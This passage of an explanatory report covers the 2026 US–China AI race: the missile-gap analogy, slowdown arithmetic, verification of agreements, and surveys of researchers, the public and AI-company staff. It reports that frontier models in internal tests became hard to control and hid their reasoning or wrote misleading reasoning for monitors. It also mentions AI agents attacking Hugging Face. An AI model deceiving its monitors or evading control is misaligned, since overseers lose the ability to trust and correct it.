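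A country that is falling behind might be the most tempted to break such a rule. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Bessent's description also doesn't specify how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approved 500 targets in ten minutes would be involved, but would have only about a second to consider each one.

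The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead. China would have needed to find out quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack. The channel would help if China believed the answer.

None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In Tan's model, a limited disaster doesn't stop a race, because the winner still takes everything. The governments' response to the incidents of 2026 fits that prediction so far, though only a few months have passed. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

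### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an overestimated rival before. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead. The following year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. They based this largely on what they thought Soviet factories could produce, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, favoured high estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

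From August 1960, satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States had been ahead all along, but it still later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force during the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. The American build-up was probably one reason, though Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis.

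The case shows that a race can continue after the reason for starting it proves false. It also supports Rendall and colleagues' suspicion of groups that have inside information and would profit from competition. American AI companies know more about the technology than most officials do, and some of them have used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation.

But the comparison with AI has limits. The missiles Americans feared did not exist, whereas Chinese AI models do, and anyone can download and test them. Americans may instead be overestimating Beijing's determination to build superintelligence, which a satellite can't photograph. Missiles were also dangerous mainly if someone fired them, while an AI system could escape its makers' control during development, so racing against an imaginary rival could do more harm this time.

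### Whether one country can slow down alone

The United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, even if China carried on regardless, as opponents of an American slowdown often argue it would. How long it could do so depends on the size of that lead.

The lag of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, suggests that the United States leads China by about four months. If American developers stopped completely while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a four-month lead would be gone in four months, and a six-week pause would leave two and a half months of it. This measure covers only public models, and either country may have better unreleased ones. China's weakness in chips may also let the United States pull ahead again after a pause, if automated research depends on running huge numbers of AI researchers.

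Copying helps Chinese developers catch up. They can learn from published research, train their models on the answers of American ones, or steal secrets, but they can't copy what nobody has built yet. Suppose half of their progress comes from copying, the United States pauses for a year, and China draws level after four months. It then continues at half its previous speed. By the end of the year it is four months ahead, compared with eight if it had never relied on copying.

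By the same reasoning, there is a limit to what the United States can gain by going faster. A rival that copies everything four months later stays four months behind however fast the United States goes, so going faster would bring dangerous capabilities to both countries sooner. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, and the share probably varies between companies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could slow down later. With a large enough lead, it could spend part of the time on safety during the most dangerous period. This agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader chooses to use it that way, and Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern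 about whether superintelligence would be safe. They also object that China might attack before the United States finished.

A slowdown longer than the lead would need China's agreement and some way to check that both sides were complying. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could together provide that check. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most AI, because a project to build it would be separate from the civilian economy.

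OpenAI's shift of chips away from its most advanced models in August 2026 casts doubt on satellite monitoring, because a satellite would have seen the same buildings using about the same amount of power. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and both governments would want to keep some of that secret. Agreements that rely on counting data centres would also weaken over time if better methods eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect.

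But even imperfect inspections can deter cheating. In the lower-risk version of the earlier game, a state that cheats on an agreement gains 20 if its rival never notices. If the rival notices early enough to join the race on equal terms, the cheater loses 20. A state therefore loses on average by cheating if the chance of early detection is above 50%, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Knowing more about a rival may not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study this question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, each firm facing a high risk of disaster would stop only if its rivals did. When firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others will stop first. But Tan warns that good monitoring could cause a panic near the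 end, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefits.

China can make the same argument about the United States, with some evidence, since Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have offered to slow down if the other did. Each could be right that the other would refuse, but either could easily find out by making such an offer.

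## What researchers, employees and the public say about the race

Neither government has asked the other whether it would join a mutual slowdown, but AI researchers have answered a similar question. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

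### More safety research, but not a slower pace

In each survey, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Safety research here means work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than making AI more capable.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
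| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts later gave it as 49% in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* With either figure, most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed can't have caused that part of it.

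Respondents could ask for more safety research without saying whether the money should come from capability research or whether new models should wait for the results. AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. In 2024, 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year, but many of the researchers who want more safety research evidently don't want a slowdown.

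With a response rate of 10%, the views of people who didn't reply matter a great deal. If r is the response rate, a the share of respondents who hold an opinion and b the share of everyone else who does, the share among all those invited is

ra + (1 − r)b

Overall support for more safety research would fall below half only if support among those who didn't reply were under 48%, which is 24 percentage points lower than among those who did. A gap that large is possible. On speed, even a small gap between the two groups could put either side ahead.

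In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts argues that a large gap between respondents and other researchers is unlikely because its invitations don't mention risk and it pays people to take part. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group. This is good evidence that the 5% didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to reply. But the evidence concerns estimates of risk, not opinions on speed, and comes from a survey with a higher response rate.

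The sample also probably includes too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws its sample from. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

In a newer, much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop included. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a narrow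 majority from a minority.

### How wording changes the answer

The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts of full automation. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance by 2042. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and they gave that a 50% chance by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, neither date is much use for planning.

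Wording also explains much of an apparent conflict between two surveys. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). These results are compatible, because a researcher could give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

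O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts, in turn, objects to the response rate of O'Donovan's survey, which went to 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 and yielded 4,260 analysed answers, about 4%. Despite this dispute, neither group's survey found a majority hostile to AI. In O'Donovan's, 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

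In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly, though a developer could say it was doing both.

### The public and security professionals

The public is more worried than researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control.

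The pollsters didn't ask whether AI was moving too fast. Gallup came closer in spring 2025, when it asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's question did mention that rules might slow development, but it combined safety with data security, which is popular on its own. Gallup also didn't ask people to suppose that China would keep developing AI at full speed.

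Non-response affects these polls differently. YouGov recruits people who have signed up for online surveys, then weights their answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much people like technology. Still, the sample would have to be very unusual for the true share to be a majority when the poll found 9%.

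National security professionals have more influence over whether the United States races. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them, including former under-secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. In the models of rival states, a similar comparison determines whether restraint benefits a state. But the respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause, supported the survey.

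Experts also rate competition as a danger in itself. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists "competitive dynamics" among the risks the experts considered most severe. The experts thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society took cost-effective precautions. Competitive dynamics was not one of the five, so they seem to think precautions can reduce that risk.

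### What employees report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

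Some of Mills' sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us."

Some insiders think companies should keep their strongest models internal. This would stop outsiders from misusing them, but it might not slow the race, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

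IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* points out that Mills doesn't name the employees. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a reporter. If a tenth of a company's staff are alarmed, and each of them is ten times as likely to talk as a colleague who isn't, just over half of those who talk will be alarmed. Mills' report is therefore weak evidence of how many employees are afraid. It is better evidence of what the models did, because a few reliable witnesses are enough to establish that a model hid its reasoning. Testers had already seen similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

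Other employees have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose them suggests that he probably meant what he said, though he could still be mistaken about the danger.

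Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at at least 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

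### Motives for alarm and for reassurance

Some outsiders suspect that the companies benefit from these warnings. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says that doomsday arguments help the leading laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, which may appeal to investors.

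Coxon claims the opposite. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Executives also have reasons to hide fear, since frightened customers and regulators could cost them sales. Jensen Huang calls the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need and would lose business if they slowed down. Executives' public statements are therefore poor evidence of what they believe, whether those statements are alarming or reassuring.

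### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Private emails are harder to explain as marketing than public statements. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The two sides have since made many of the founders' emails public.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He added that their project would support regulation. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

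In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to create a dictatorship. They objected to giving Musk control of OpenAI for the same reason. By December 2018, Musk thought OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside DeepMind unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year.

These emails are direct evidence of enmity, the fear of a rival's victory that lowers safety in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But the founders did not write that they would take less care to win, and their fears about DeepMind do not establish what DeepMind intended. The emails were also partly a sales pitch, since Altman was trying to interest a wealthy backer. Each side in the lawsuit also had reason to publish the emails that helped its case.

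### Slowing together and slowing alone

In several of the models, every competitor wants to slow down, but only if the others do too. A researcher testing this would have to ask the same people about slowing down together and about slowing down alone.

| How a competitor sees the race | Wants everyone to slow down? | Would slow down alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Trust dilemma | Yes | Only if it expects its rivals to slow down too |
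| Its own part in the race adds more danger than winning is worth | Yes | Yes |
| The danger is small | No | No |

The surveys cover only the first question. In 2023, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and it says it barely changes its questions between surveys. The 34% who wanted a slower pace were therefore choosing a joint slowdown. Some might have answered differently if the slowdown had applied only to their own country or employer.

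Altman's 2015 email fits the first two rows of the table because he assumed that others would carry on. The calls for a common pace that he and Amodei made in 2026 also fit both rows. These calls don't show which row is right, since an executive who asks everyone to slow down loses nothing if the others refuse. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model without waiting for its rivals is stronger evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage alone, but only for six weeks.

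Irving belongs in the third row. He thinks that companies exaggerate how much of the race is a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop. Whether a company has reason to stop depends on how much stopping would reduce the danger, as well as on his estimate of how large the danger is. If one company stopped and the chance of extinction fell only from 50% to 49% because its rivals carried on, its managers might still prefer to keep trying to win. If the chance fell to 30%, they would have a strong reason to stop even if nobody followed.

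Employees with similar fears about AI have made different decisions about whether to stay at AI companies. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work there directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, which he could not provide from inside a company.
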